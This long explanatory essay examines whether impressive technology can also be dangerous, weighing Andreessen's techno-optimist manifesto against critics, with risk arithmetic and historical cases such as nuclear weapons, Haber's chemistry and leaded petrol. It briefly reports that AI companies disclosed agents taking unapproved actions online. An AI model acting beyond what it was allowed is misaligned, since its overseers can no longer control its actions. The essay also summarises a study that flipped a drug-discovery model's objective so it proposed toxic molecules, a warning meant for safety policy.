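# Can an impressive technology also be dangerous? The techno-optimist thesis and the arguments against it

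## The thesis, its versions and its terms

Techno-optimism is a family of views that technology makes human life better and will continue to do so. Its adherents point to longer lives, cheaper food and lighting, and less infectious disease, and many conclude that societies should develop new technology faster and restrain it less. Few critics deny this history. The two sides disagree about what it implies for a particular new technology, which in recent years has usually been artificial intelligence (AI).

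Some techno-optimists argue or imply the stronger claim that a technology's power is no reason to fear it, because sophisticated tools turn out to be good for us. The bluntest wording of this thesis comes from an opponent, the journalist Matt Yglesias (2023). In *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, he called the AI companies' plan to build superintelligent systems self-evidently risky, except to someone convinced that "it's just not possible for something that's technologically impressive to also be bad". That sentence combines several claims of very different strength, and "impressive" can refer both to how remarkable a technology looks and to what it can do.

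### Impressiveness, capability, hazard, risk and harm

A pressure cooker shows how these terms differ. Its *capability* is what it can bring about when someone uses it. It cooks dried beans in a fraction of the usual time because the trapped steam lets the water get hotter than it could in an open pot. Its *impressiveness* is how remarkable it seems to the people looking at it. A digital display makes the cooker more impressive without improving how it cooks. The *hazard* is the feature that could cause harm under some conditions, here the steam under pressure. *Harm* is damage that has already happened to people or to what they value, such as a scalded arm. The *risk* is the set of possible harms, each weighted by its probability, which here means a fair chance of a small burn over the years and a very small chance of a bad one.

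The steam pressure that lets a pressure cooker cook quickly is also what makes it dangerous. A manufacturer can remove the hazard only by selling an ordinary pot instead, so keeping the short cooking time means lowering the risk with a release valve and a locking lid. Safety engineers call removing a hazard inherent safety and lowering its risk secondary prevention. "Risk" (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the distinction with a factory that either replaces its inflammable materials or keeps them and installs fire extinguishers. Engineers prefer to remove a hazard where they can, because one that remains can still cause an accident through an unforeseen chain of events.

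Technologies also differ in how they cause harm. A technology is *dual use* if the same knowledge or equipment can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, as nuclear fission heats reactors and powers bombs. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. *Misalignment*, a term specific to AI, is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Misalignment and ordinary accidents can cause harm without anyone intending it.

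### The arithmetic of expected harm

The word "risk" has at least five technical meanings in the literature that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. The standard one in many disciplines is a statistical expectation: the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by some measure of its severity, commonly the number of deaths. The usage is younger than one might think. It entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear power plants from 1975, and several philosophers still object that it leaves out things a risk assessment ought to include. For machines that have accidents, the calculation is short:

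expected harm per year = expected number of accidents per year × harm in each accident

Suppose a machine has 100 accidents a year, and each kills one person. Engineers then build a successor that is 1,000 times as destructive when it fails, but they are so careful with it that it has only one accident a year.

| Machine | Accidents per year | Deaths in each | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
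| Original | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Successor | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successor at break-even | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

The makers of the successor can truthfully advertise that accidents have fallen by 99 per cent, even though expected deaths have risen tenfold. In general, if the harm per accident grows by a factor *k* while the number of accidents shrinks by a factor *s*, expected harm changes by the factor *k*/*s*, which here is 1,000/100. To be no worse than the original, the successor may have at most one accident in ten years.

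At that break-even rate, most years pass without any deaths. Somebody who watches the machine for five years has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no accident, even though it kills as many people on average as a machine that kills a hundred every year. A short clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety for machines whose failures are rare but severe.

The inputs also differ in quality. The original machine's accident rate is known from long use, but a new design's rate is an expert's estimate, which can be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying the probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but if they are in the same factory hall, a single fire or the same maintenance error repeated on each can destroy them all.

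More capable machines need not do more harm. Expected harm falls when *s* grows faster than *k*, as seems to have happened with passenger aircraft. A crash can kill hundreds of people, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2023 that airworthiness regulation keeps aeroplanes "unbelievably safe". The calculation also leaves out benefits. A successor that saved 5,000 lives a year through its ordinary work would be worth having despite its 1,000 expected deaths, though its makers would still have good reason to reduce those deaths.

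### Five versions of the thesis

The belief that impressive technology is nothing to fear can rest on any of the following:

- The *guarantee claim*: a sufficiently sophisticated technology is always beneficial on balance.
- The *decoupling claim*: a gain in capability gives no reason to expect a gain in risk.
- The *neutrality claim*: technologies are neither good nor bad, and only their users do good or harm.
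- The *track-record argument*: past technologies had good results, so the next one will too.
- The *correction claim*: further technology will repair whatever harm a technology does.

People easily confuse the guarantee claim with the decoupling claim because both are reassuring. Someone who holds the guarantee claim finds a machine's power comforting, and grows more confident as the machine grows more sophisticated. Someone who holds the more modest decoupling claim thinks only that power is no reason for concern. If told that the successor machine is 1,000 times as destructive, she would reply that this alone is no reason to expect more deaths, and would ask about the accident rate. She may still think the machine is dangerous for other reasons, for instance because its makers cut corners.

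The guarantee claim does not entail the decoupling claim either. A technology can carry a larger risk than its predecessor and still be beneficial on balance, if its benefits have grown faster than its risk. Someone who believes the guarantee claim could therefore accept every figure in the table without giving up the claim. Defending the decoupling claim, however, requires an argument about *k* and *s*, either that people tend to make machines safer at least as fast as they make them stronger, or that most gains in capability add nothing to the harm in each accident.

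The neutrality claim is not a reason to think a technology is safe without a further premise about its users, since someone can consistently believe that only people do harm and that people with stronger tools will do more of it. The track-record argument, unlike the rest, is an inference, and it has stronger and weaker versions. In the discussion beneath *The technology bucket error*, a 2023 forum post on treating "technology" as a single kind of thing, one commenter defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb comparable to "lying is bad", which is usually right but can be overturned by enough evidence. That version is much easier to defend than a proof from history. People who make the correction claim concede that harm will occur but trust that it will be corrected afterwards.

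### What Andreessen wrote and what critics attribute to him

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), a long blog post, set off much of the recent argument. Marc Andreessen, who co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, published it on 16 October 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he co-founded. It consists mainly of short declarations, many of which begin with "We believe". He says that everything good follows from economic growth, that technology is the only source of growth that does not run out, and that free markets direct technology towards what people want. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" and says that slowing it down causes deaths it would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. Under the heading "The Enemy", he lists ideas he wants readers to reject, including existential risk, tech ethics, risk management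 and the Precautionary Principle, the rule that a serious but unproven danger can justify holding a technology back. Instead of endnotes, the manifesto has a list of "patron saints", including Ada Lovelace and John von Neumann.

Andreessen's text clearly contains two of the five versions, the correction claim and the track record. He applies the correction claim to every material problem, whether nature or technology created it. He relies heavily on the track record, listing problems and the inventions that answered them: the Green Revolution for starvation, electric lighting for darkness, vaccines for pandemics. He also argues that "300 years of history" prove that technology raises wages. He cites William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of the economic value it produces, while the other 98 per cent goes to the rest of society. If that figure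 is right, it explains why inventions that people buy willingly do so much good for people other than the inventor. But it doesn't measure how much harm falls on people who never bought the product.

Yglesias described the whole manifesto as making the guarantee claim. The "fallacy" he identified is the step from the true premise that technological progress has been an enormous net good to the false conclusion that every instance of it is good. VentureBeat likewise wrote in its news summary, *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety*, that Andreessen believes progress under free markets "will invariably lead to society's betterment".

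The manifesto does not contain the word "invariably" or any equivalent claim about each individual technology. Andreessen comes close when he writes that "Intelligence makes everything better" and that "All the machines work for us", and when he expects people always to remain the masters of technology. But he also writes "we are not Utopians", professes a belief in risk and "leaps into the unknown", and grants that machines take some choices out of our lives, a loss he considers "more than offset" by material abundance. The fair reading is that he claims a large and dependable net benefit from technology as a whole, in language so sweeping that readers could take it to cover every technology.

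A reader commenting on Yglesias's essay made the related complaint that techno-optimists think activists and officials are the wrong people to decide which progress to allow, not that all progress is good. Many techno-optimists probably reason this way, and Andreessen's attacks on bureaucracy and central planning fit this view well. But this is a claim about who is competent to judge, and it would not change how dangerous a given machine is.

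Andreessen implies the decoupling claim but never argues for it. He wants to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity", and to raise everyone's energy use a thousandfold once poorer countries have caught up with richer ones. He doesn't consider whether risk would increase along the way, and he promises to explain to worried people that their fears are unwarranted. He does include a 1953 quotation in which an American atomic energy commissioner calls atomic weapons a shield. Marcus objected that Andreessen leaves out Chernobyl, thalidomide and the threat of nuclear war, and he is right about those. He went too far in adding climate change, since Andreessen does say that carbon emissions per head in the United States are lower than they were a century ago.

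The manifesto doesn't make the neutrality claim, which is perhaps surprising in a defence of technology. Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't care" about a person's ethnicity, religion or gender, but he means that anybody can take part in building it. Elsewhere he calls technology liberating, and its advancement one of the most virtuous things people can do. This praise is hard to reconcile with the view that tools have no moral tendency of their own.

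### Optimism as a judgement on a spread of outcomes

Most of the manifesto's sentences have the form "technology does such-and-such". Nobody can know that about a technology that does not yet exist, so philosophers have looked for a definition of techno-optimism that allows for probabilities. Peter Königs defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that technology has a favourable distribution of possible outcomes, after considering how good or bad each outcome is and how likely it is. The definition also works for a single technology. "Favourable" means that we should prefer the arrival of the technology to the status quo.

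Königs tests the definition on three imagined technologies. The first is certain to do more good than harm. The second has a high probability of a significant net benefit and a small probability of a negligible net loss. Someone who believes either of these things about a technology is an optimist about it. The third has roughly an 80 per cent chance of a net benefit and a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Königs classes someone who believes these odds as a pessimist, even though the most likely outcome is good. He remarks that if somebody declared himself optimistic about AI because there was only a 20 per cent chance that it would destroy civilisation, we would suspect a cynical joke.

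An expected-value calculation supports Königs, within limits. Let *B* be the value of the benefit and *L* the loss from extinction. The expected value of going ahead is 0.8*B* − 0.2*L*, which is positive only if the benefit is worth more than a quarter of what extinction would destroy. Some people who expect technology to abolish ageing and poverty might believe that it is. Königs does not commit himself to this method, and he admits that many real distributions are much harder to judge than his three. He also asks how small the probability of extinction would have to be before we should welcome superintelligent AI, a question his definition does not settle.

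The public debate often confuses the judgement that a technology will probably turn out well with the judgement that it is safe enough to welcome. A person can hold the first and reject the second. Commenters on *The technology bucket error* drew the same distinction. One imagined a 90 per cent chance of abundance and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and concluded that AI would then be no exception to the rule that technologies are generally good, but would still carry far too much risk, given the stakes and the difficulty of reversing course.

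Königs developed his account in reply to Danaher's *Techno-Optimism*, which defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. On that definition, an optimist must think that technology helps to make the world good overall, not just better. Königs objects that someone who believes technology will make the world much better is clearly a techno-optimist, even if she has never formed an opinion on whether good outweighs evil in the universe. Danaher's definition fits single inventions even less well, since one can have high hopes for gene editing without expecting it to make good outweigh bad. Königs's main reason for preferring his own definition is practical. People ask whether to be optimistic because they have to decide whether to release, regulate or stop a technology. To decide, they need to know whether it will make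 things better or worse, and how likely each is, which makes his definition the more useful one for a question about danger. Both philosophers regard strong forms of techno-optimism as difficult to justify, and Danaher defends only a modest version that depends on what people choose to do.

### The camps of 2026

The manifesto is still in circulation. Andreessen's firm reposted an old podcast episode about it on 1 January 2026, under the title *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. That September, a public row over AI led several news organisations to publish guides to the factions. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September, warning that the leading developers were gambling with people's lives. In the weeks before his resignation, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI had disclosed that some of their AI agents had taken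 unapproved actions on the internet.

In Texas Public Radio's guide *The AI safety debate is confusing*, the people nearest to the thesis are the effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and an overlapping "tech right" that also wants American dominance. Besides Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, the guide names David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, has argued against calls for a slowdown. Africanews says the accelerationists believe in technology's inevitability and its "fundamental benefit for society", and notes that they also make their fortunes from it. The guide also places Yann LeCun in this camp. He is a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and has long dismissed warnings of existential danger as overblown.

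These people do not all rely on the same version of the thesis, and some of their arguments do not fit any of the five. For example, members of the tech right say that regulation would let China overtake the United States. That argument is compatible with AI being extremely dangerous, and may even be stronger if it is.

Their opponents agree on even less. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped launch modern AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, warn that autonomous systems could cause catastrophe or extinction. Many effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources, share that worry and fund research on it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called for slower development, though his company continues to build AI. Timnit Gebru and other specialists in AI ethics want to focus on harm that AI already does, such as biased hiring software and mass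 surveillance, and some of them consider talk of extinction a distraction. Texas Public Radio reports that the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both demanded restrictions at a conference in Washington, though they disagreed about which ones. Another group considers AI a "normal technology" and rejects both utopian and dystopian accounts of it.

Some people who call themselves techno-optimists also oppose the strong thesis. Marcus called himself one in the same post in which he attacked the manifesto. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, answered Andreessen with a 10,000-word essay titled "My techno-optimism", according to Fortune (2023).

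### What it would take to refute each version

The guarantee claim includes the word "always", so a single sophisticated technology that did more harm than good is enough to refute it. Yglesias's examples are the past decade's improvements in making and distributing fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as well as crack cocaine and cigarettes. A defender could dispute two of these examples. Fentanyl is also a valuable anaesthetic, so the balance of good and harm depends on whether one counts the drug as a whole or only the improvements in illegal supply. Cigarettes have no such medical use, but few people would call them sophisticated.

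The defender might then raise the standard for "sufficiently sophisticated" whenever a counterexample turns up. This protects the claim, but inventions that fall short of the standard can no longer count as evidence for it, and vaccines and electric light might be struck from that list along with the cigarette. The defender also has to specify which population "on balance" refers to. Ships that could cross oceans greatly benefited the people who sailed them but, as Yglesias points out, were not good for the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

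A single bad case decides much less for the remaining versions. Someone who holds the decoupling claim can admit that a powerful machine killed thousands of people and still deny that its power gave any reason to expect this. Answering that defense requires showing that capability and risk tend to rise together, or describing a mechanism that links them. The neutrality claim depends on what it means for a tool to do something, which a count of deaths can't settle. A track-record argument with "probably" in its conclusion still holds despite any number of exceptions, as long as they remain exceptions and the next technology resembles the earlier ones. Defenders of the correction claim, even in Andreessen's unrestricted wording, can answer every unrepaired harm by saying that the remedy hasn't arrived yet. These weaker versions are also the ones that thoughtful techno-optimists are likely to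 hold, and they need a much longer examination than the guarantee claim.

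## Whether a tool is neutral and only its user does harm

People who call technology neutral often have something like a hammer in mind. Noam Chomsky reportedly said that a hammer doesn't care whether someone builds a house with it or crushes a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry has noted that GPS, a product of the nuclear missile programme, now helps to deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes both remarks and observes that people usually treat the neutrality of technology as obvious and seldom argue for it. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

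1. A tool has no aims of its own.
2. Harm comes from somebody's aims.
3. So when someone does harm with a tool, the blame belongs to that person and not to the tool.

The conclusion concerns only blame, so it needs a further step before it can reassure anybody about a powerful technology.

The first premise holds for hammers and for nearly everything else people have made. In an article on the website of IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Danaher points out that the premise would fail for a technology that developed its own preferences and acted on them. Some people fear that AI systems that choose their own steps could do this. For ordinary tools, the problems are in the second premise and the further step.

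### Andreessen's concession

Andreessen made the neutrality claim in an essay for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published four months before his manifesto, which doesn't contain it. In the essay he dismissed four common fears about AI but accepted a fifth, that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". He called this in some sense a tautology, because technology is a tool and people have always used tools for good and bad, starting with fire and rocks.

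Andreessen grants that AI will make it easier to do bad things. This says more than that any tool can serve a bad purpose, which is close to a tautology, because it predicts that a criminal will be able to do more next year than this year. That prediction could turn out false, as it would for a technology that helped only honest people. By granting it, Andreessen accepts that a gain in capability is some reason to expect more harm from misuse, and so gives up the decoupling claim for that kind of harm. He still thinks that the remedies will outweigh it.

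### Pitt's defence and the Long Island bridges

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher of technology, published the most explicit defence of neutrality in 2014. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises. The first is that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could identify those values by examining the artefacts. The second is that we can't. Pitt concludes that artefacts either contain no values or contain them only in the trivial sense that people made decisions while building them, as they do in everything else.

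Pitt's main example is a set of road bridges that the political theorist Langdon Winner made famous. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) argued that technical objects can have political qualities. According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses deliberately built the overpasses across the Long Island parkways too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport away from the beaches. Pitt asks us to point to the racism in a drawing of such an overpass. We can point to the bridge's height, but that is just a measurement like the depth of the roadbed, and on the bridge itself we find bricks and stone.

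Miller replies that we find the value by asking what the height is for. Under his test, an artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform it well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. City benches with high bars between the seats pass the test, since the bars stop homeless people from lying down. Miller also argues that such values matter because they last. Buses still don't fit under the overpasses Moses built when segregation was common, even though public attitudes have changed a great deal since.

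Historians dispute Winner's account of the bridges, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. Heyndels thinks the dispute hardly matters to the philosophy, because Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and a merely possible racist bridge would refute him. That is a fair argument against Pitt, but an imaginary bridge isn't evidence of how often real designers do such things. The benches are better evidence for that. Heyndels also finds part of Miller's reply unconvincing, including his attack on Pitt's first premise. Heyndels's own objection is that Pitt describes the bridge only as a physical object. Artefacts are things people make to do something, and once we include their function in the description, we can investigate that function much as biologists investigate the functions of organs.

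Pitt probably loses this argument, but winning it would not make any technology safer. A tall bus cannot go under the overpass whether or not the overpass contains a value. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* likewise notes that people have smothered their relatives with pillows, but that guns are much more "biased toward killing people". Someone who denies that guns contain values can still expect quarrels to cause more deaths in a house with a gun. A tool's design makes some acts easy and others hard, and people do more of what is easy.

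A tool might also change what its user wants. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller contrasts his own experience with Geoffrey Canada's. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service and felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager made him feel like a superhero, and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Two accounts don't show how common either reaction is. But if Canada's is at all common, we can't assume that a user's aims stay the same once they have the tool.

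### Harm that nobody intends

Accidents are the clearest exception to the second premise. A driver who skids on ice and hits a pedestrian did not intend harm, and often nobody else involved did either. The historian Melvin Kranzberg was more interested in unintended harm that develops more slowly. In *Technology and History*, Kranzberg (1986) stated what he called his first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that technical developments often have consequences far beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different places.

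Kranzberg's example is the insecticide DDT. Farmers and health officials used it to raise harvests and kill disease-carrying insects, and it did both. Used on a massive scale, it also threatened the food chain of birds, fish and eventually people. Western countries banned it, since they could afford slightly more expensive substitutes. India kept using it, mainly against malaria. According to World Health Organization figures Kranzberg cites, DDT cut Indian malaria cases in the 1950s and 1960s from 100 million a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500. Neither the American farmer nor the Indian health official wanted to poison fish. The results differed because of the chemical, the scale of its use and what each country needed, so no one could have predicted the difference from the users' aims alone.

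Schatzberg and Vinsel (2018), in *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws*, complain that Kranzberg hardly makes the first law "crystal clear". Miller uses "not neutral" to refer to values that designers build in, while Kranzberg uses it to refer to effects, including effects that nobody built in. Kranzberg's meaning is the one that matters for danger, and Pitt's argument doesn't address it.

A defender could widen the second premise to include carelessness. Most accidents would then trace back to a person, such as an engineer who skipped a test. This preserves the claim about blame but removes any reassurance it offered, because careless people are far more common than murderous ones and good intentions don't guarantee safety. Iba (2014) accepts this consequence in the title of his paper, *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*. He thinks critics of technology should criticise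 human beings instead, and he grants that what humans have done with technology has often been bad.

### What a stronger tool adds

Suppose, though, that neutrality is entirely right about deliberate harm, and that no tool ever changes what anybody wants. The expected harm from misuse would still depend on the tool:

expected deaths = people with access × share who use it to kill × deaths per use

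If a million people had kitchen knives, and one in 100,000 of them used a knife to kill one person in a given year, ten people would die. If the same million people instead had a weapon that kills 10,000 at a time, and the same ten people each used it once, 100,000 people would die, although nobody had become more malicious. To bring the expected number of deaths back to ten, we would have to restrict the weapon to a hundred people.

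Governments handle nuclear weapons in roughly this way, by keeping them from almost everyone. Neither a knife nor a nuclear bomb is morally responsible for the harm done with it, but governments restrict the bomb far more tightly. The formula is only a starting point, though, because the few people who control nuclear weapons are not a random sample and they deter one another.

Andreessen writes that plutonium is hard to come by, whereas AI is "math and code" that anybody can learn from free courses, so a ban would require totalitarian policing. This may be a good argument against a ban, but such easy access also increases the risk of misuse. Scarcity keeps the first term of the formula small for nuclear weapons, and he says AI is not scarce. He exaggerates a little, because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. But once a developer has released a finished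 model for download, copying it is easy.

### Dual use and the drug-discovery model

The best-known demonstration of dual use in AI began with a request for a conference talk. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, makes software that proposes new drug molecules. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the company had to prepare a presentation on how people might misuse such software. The host was the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive, Ekins, describes a thought experiment that "evolved into a computational proof".

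In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe changing a drug-discovery model that normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic so that it favoured them instead. In under six hours, the model proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. This was uncomfortably close to their company's ordinary work. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company had already used the software to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

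The researchers made none of the molecules, and they withheld the operational details because they meant the paper as a warning. Some accounts of it went further than the evidence. *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) introduced an interview with two of the researchers by saying that the model could design thousands of new biochemical weapons as toxic as VX or more so. But the model produced only molecular designs and predictions of their toxicity, not weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, describes the finding more carefully. The study showed how easily someone can redirect such a model and how many candidates it then produces, but not that any particular new candidate is poisonous.

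The data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) replied within weeks, in *A different shade of grey*, that chemical weapons from AI were an "unreasonable spectre", and added drily that we already have enough chemical agents without them. The objection is serious, because if would-be poisoners already know of more lethal substances than they could ever make, a longer list helps them very little, and something else must hold them back, such as lack of skill or materials, or fear of arrest. This limits what the study shows about the danger in 2022, but it works less well against the general lesson, because software that also helped with those other obstacles could be redirected in the same way. Officials have continued to take the warning seriously. Lentzos told Scientific American that the work could be a "useful springboard" for policy, and Ekins (2024), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence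 on Chemical Security*, presented it at a seminar of the American agency that handles chemical security.

Defenders of neutrality could reasonably cite this study. The model had no aim of its own, and it generated poisons only because people changed its objective. But a model that can search equally well for medicines or poisons is hazardous for the same reason, since whoever sets the objective can use its full capability. Making it better at finding medicines will often make it better at finding poisons too, because both depend on predicting what a molecule does in the body.

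### Whether attackers and defenders gain equally

Andreessen concedes that AI will be misused. The first of his two answers is that nearly every bad use anyone has proposed is already a crime, so the police can prevent it or the courts can punish it. Bioweapons and bank fraud are already illegal, but a law that deterred enough people when a crime was difficult may not deter enough once AI has made it easier. His answer also leaves out accidents, which are often not crimes.

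His second answer is that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of "bad guys" also make it powerful in the hands of the people whose job is to stop them. He says we should therefore use it for cyberdefence and biological defence, and concludes that there is "no question" that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's.

Two sides with the same tool may not gain equally from it. In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on flawed software, increased investment by both sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high.

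My toy calculation, which is simpler than their models, shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and an attacker and a defender with equally good tools each independently find a share *x* of them. The defender repairs every flaw she finds, so the attacker can use only those he found and she missed, which on average number 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws open to the attacker |
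|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | about 1 |

As attackers and defenders both get better tools, software becomes less secure until each side finds half the flaws, and more secure after that. So Andreessen could be right about where software security ends up but wrong about the next few years.

He could also be wrong about where it ends up. Suppose the defender repairs only half of the flaws she finds before the attack comes, because hospitals and small firms are slow to install updates. The number of open flaws becomes 100 × *x* × (1 − *x*/2), which keeps rising as *x* rises. When both sides find 90 per cent of the flaws, about 50 are open to the attacker instead of 9. The outcome then depends less on the quality of the AI than on how quickly people install updates.

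Other fields have no equivalent of a software update. No treatment protects the human body against poisons in general, and a doctor who learns of a new one may still need years to develop a treatment for it. Andreessen's own example, cryptographic signatures that let people verify real videos, works only once most cameras, websites and viewers use them, while a forger needs only one audience that doesn't check. Defenders will sometimes have the advantage, but that depends on what they must do with the new capability, how long it takes and who pays for it, not just on whether they have the same tool as attackers.

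### Who is to blame, and what to expect

Pitt defends neutrality partly on moral grounds. He worries that people will blame machines for what they chose to do themselves, and he endorses the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller answers that neutrality can also serve as an excuse, since arms dealers say that they merely supply neutral tools. He also cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as a man concerned only with technical matters. Speer later wrote that he had exploited the "often blind devotion" of technicians to their tasks, and that they had no scruples because technology seemed neutral. If he was right, believing in neutrality can raise the risk of harm, because engineers who believe in it stop asking what their work is for.

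We can still accept all of Pitt's claim about responsibility. Blame concerns who should answer for a harm, and a gun can't answer for anything. But the risk of harm depends on what the tool can do, how many people have it, how carefully they use it and how well others can defend themselves. An insurer charges more to cover a warehouse of dynamite than a warehouse of shovels because the risk is greater, without making any moral judgment about the dynamite or its owner.

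## Historical technologies that were impressive and harmful

People admired each of the following technologies when it was new, and each did serious harm. The weapons were meant to kill, but the makers of the other technologies wanted to sell products such as a smoother fuel or a safer sedative. The harm from those products came from effects their makers had not looked for or had chosen to ignore.

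### Nuclear weapons

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later. Few technologies have gone so quickly from the laboratory to full use. Many of the scientists on the bomb project had fled Hitler and joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first.

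Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having built an atomic bomb. In June, a group of scientists in Chicago under James Franck urged the American government to demonstrate its bomb on uninhabited ground before using it against Japan, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000, based on early American military figures, to about 210,000, based on later Japanese-led research. The makers knew roughly what the bomb would do, so ignorance explains little of the harm. Many of them had worked on it because they feared Germany would build one first, but Germany was defeated before they finished, and by then other people were deciding how to use it.

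A defender of the guarantee claim could still argue that the bomb ended the war sooner and has since deterred other wars, which is the point of the "shield" quotation in Andreessen's manifesto. Historians dispute the first argument. The second is hard to settle while the weapons exist, because a single future war could outweigh any benefit from deterrence. It is therefore disputed whether nuclear weapons have done more harm than good, though the harm they have done is clearly enormous.

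### Haber's ammonia and Haber's gas

Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of the air, but crops can't use it in that form because its atoms are bound tightly in pairs. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to break them apart. He combined nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch, of the chemical company BASF, turned Fritz Haber's reaction for making ammonia into an industrial process, and the first full-scale plant opened in 1913. Fertiliser made this way now helps feed about half of humanity. Chemists can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, which is used to make explosives. When the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, synthetic ammonia kept German munitions factories supplied.

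Haber also led Germany's work on poison gas. On 22 April 1915, he supervised soldiers near Ypres as they opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. According to Hahn, whom Haber recruited for the gas unit, Haber said that gas would save lives by ending the war sooner. The British released chlorine that September, and the war went on for three more years. Historians disagree about how many men died on the first day. Over the whole war, gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured about a million more.

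The two inventions have less in common than people sometimes suggest. Chlorine gas did not come out of the ammonia process; German dye factories already produced it in quantity. Only the expertise and the industry carried over. The verdict therefore depends on how one divides up the chemistry, as it did with fentanyl. Haber's work as a whole has probably done far more good than harm, but the gas weapon on its own brought no lasting advantage even to the country that introduced it.

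### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, played a central part in developing two products that did what their buyers wanted. In 1921 he found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the rattle when some of the fuel in a cylinder explodes too early. Engines that didn't knock could compress their fuel more and get more power out of it.

Everyone involved had reason to know that lead was poisonous. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a scientific review, describes two earlier episodes of widespread exposure, among Roman aristocrats who used a lead compound in food and drink and among Europeans who drank contaminated alcohol in the 17th and 18th centuries. Workers who handled the new gasoline additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, soon developed an acute disease of the brain and nerves. According to *Relation of blood lead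 levels and lead in gasoline*, 80 per cent of those affected had convulsions and five died. Producers paused briefly and then resumed.

The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned of a danger to the public as well as to workers. In an April 1925 speech, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. He repeated his concerns at a federal hearing that May. A committee of experts then reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but called for longer studies.

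Henderson was right about the order of events. The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972, almost 47 years after his speech. Even then, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, because few studies yet backed it. The agency went ahead because it read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm.

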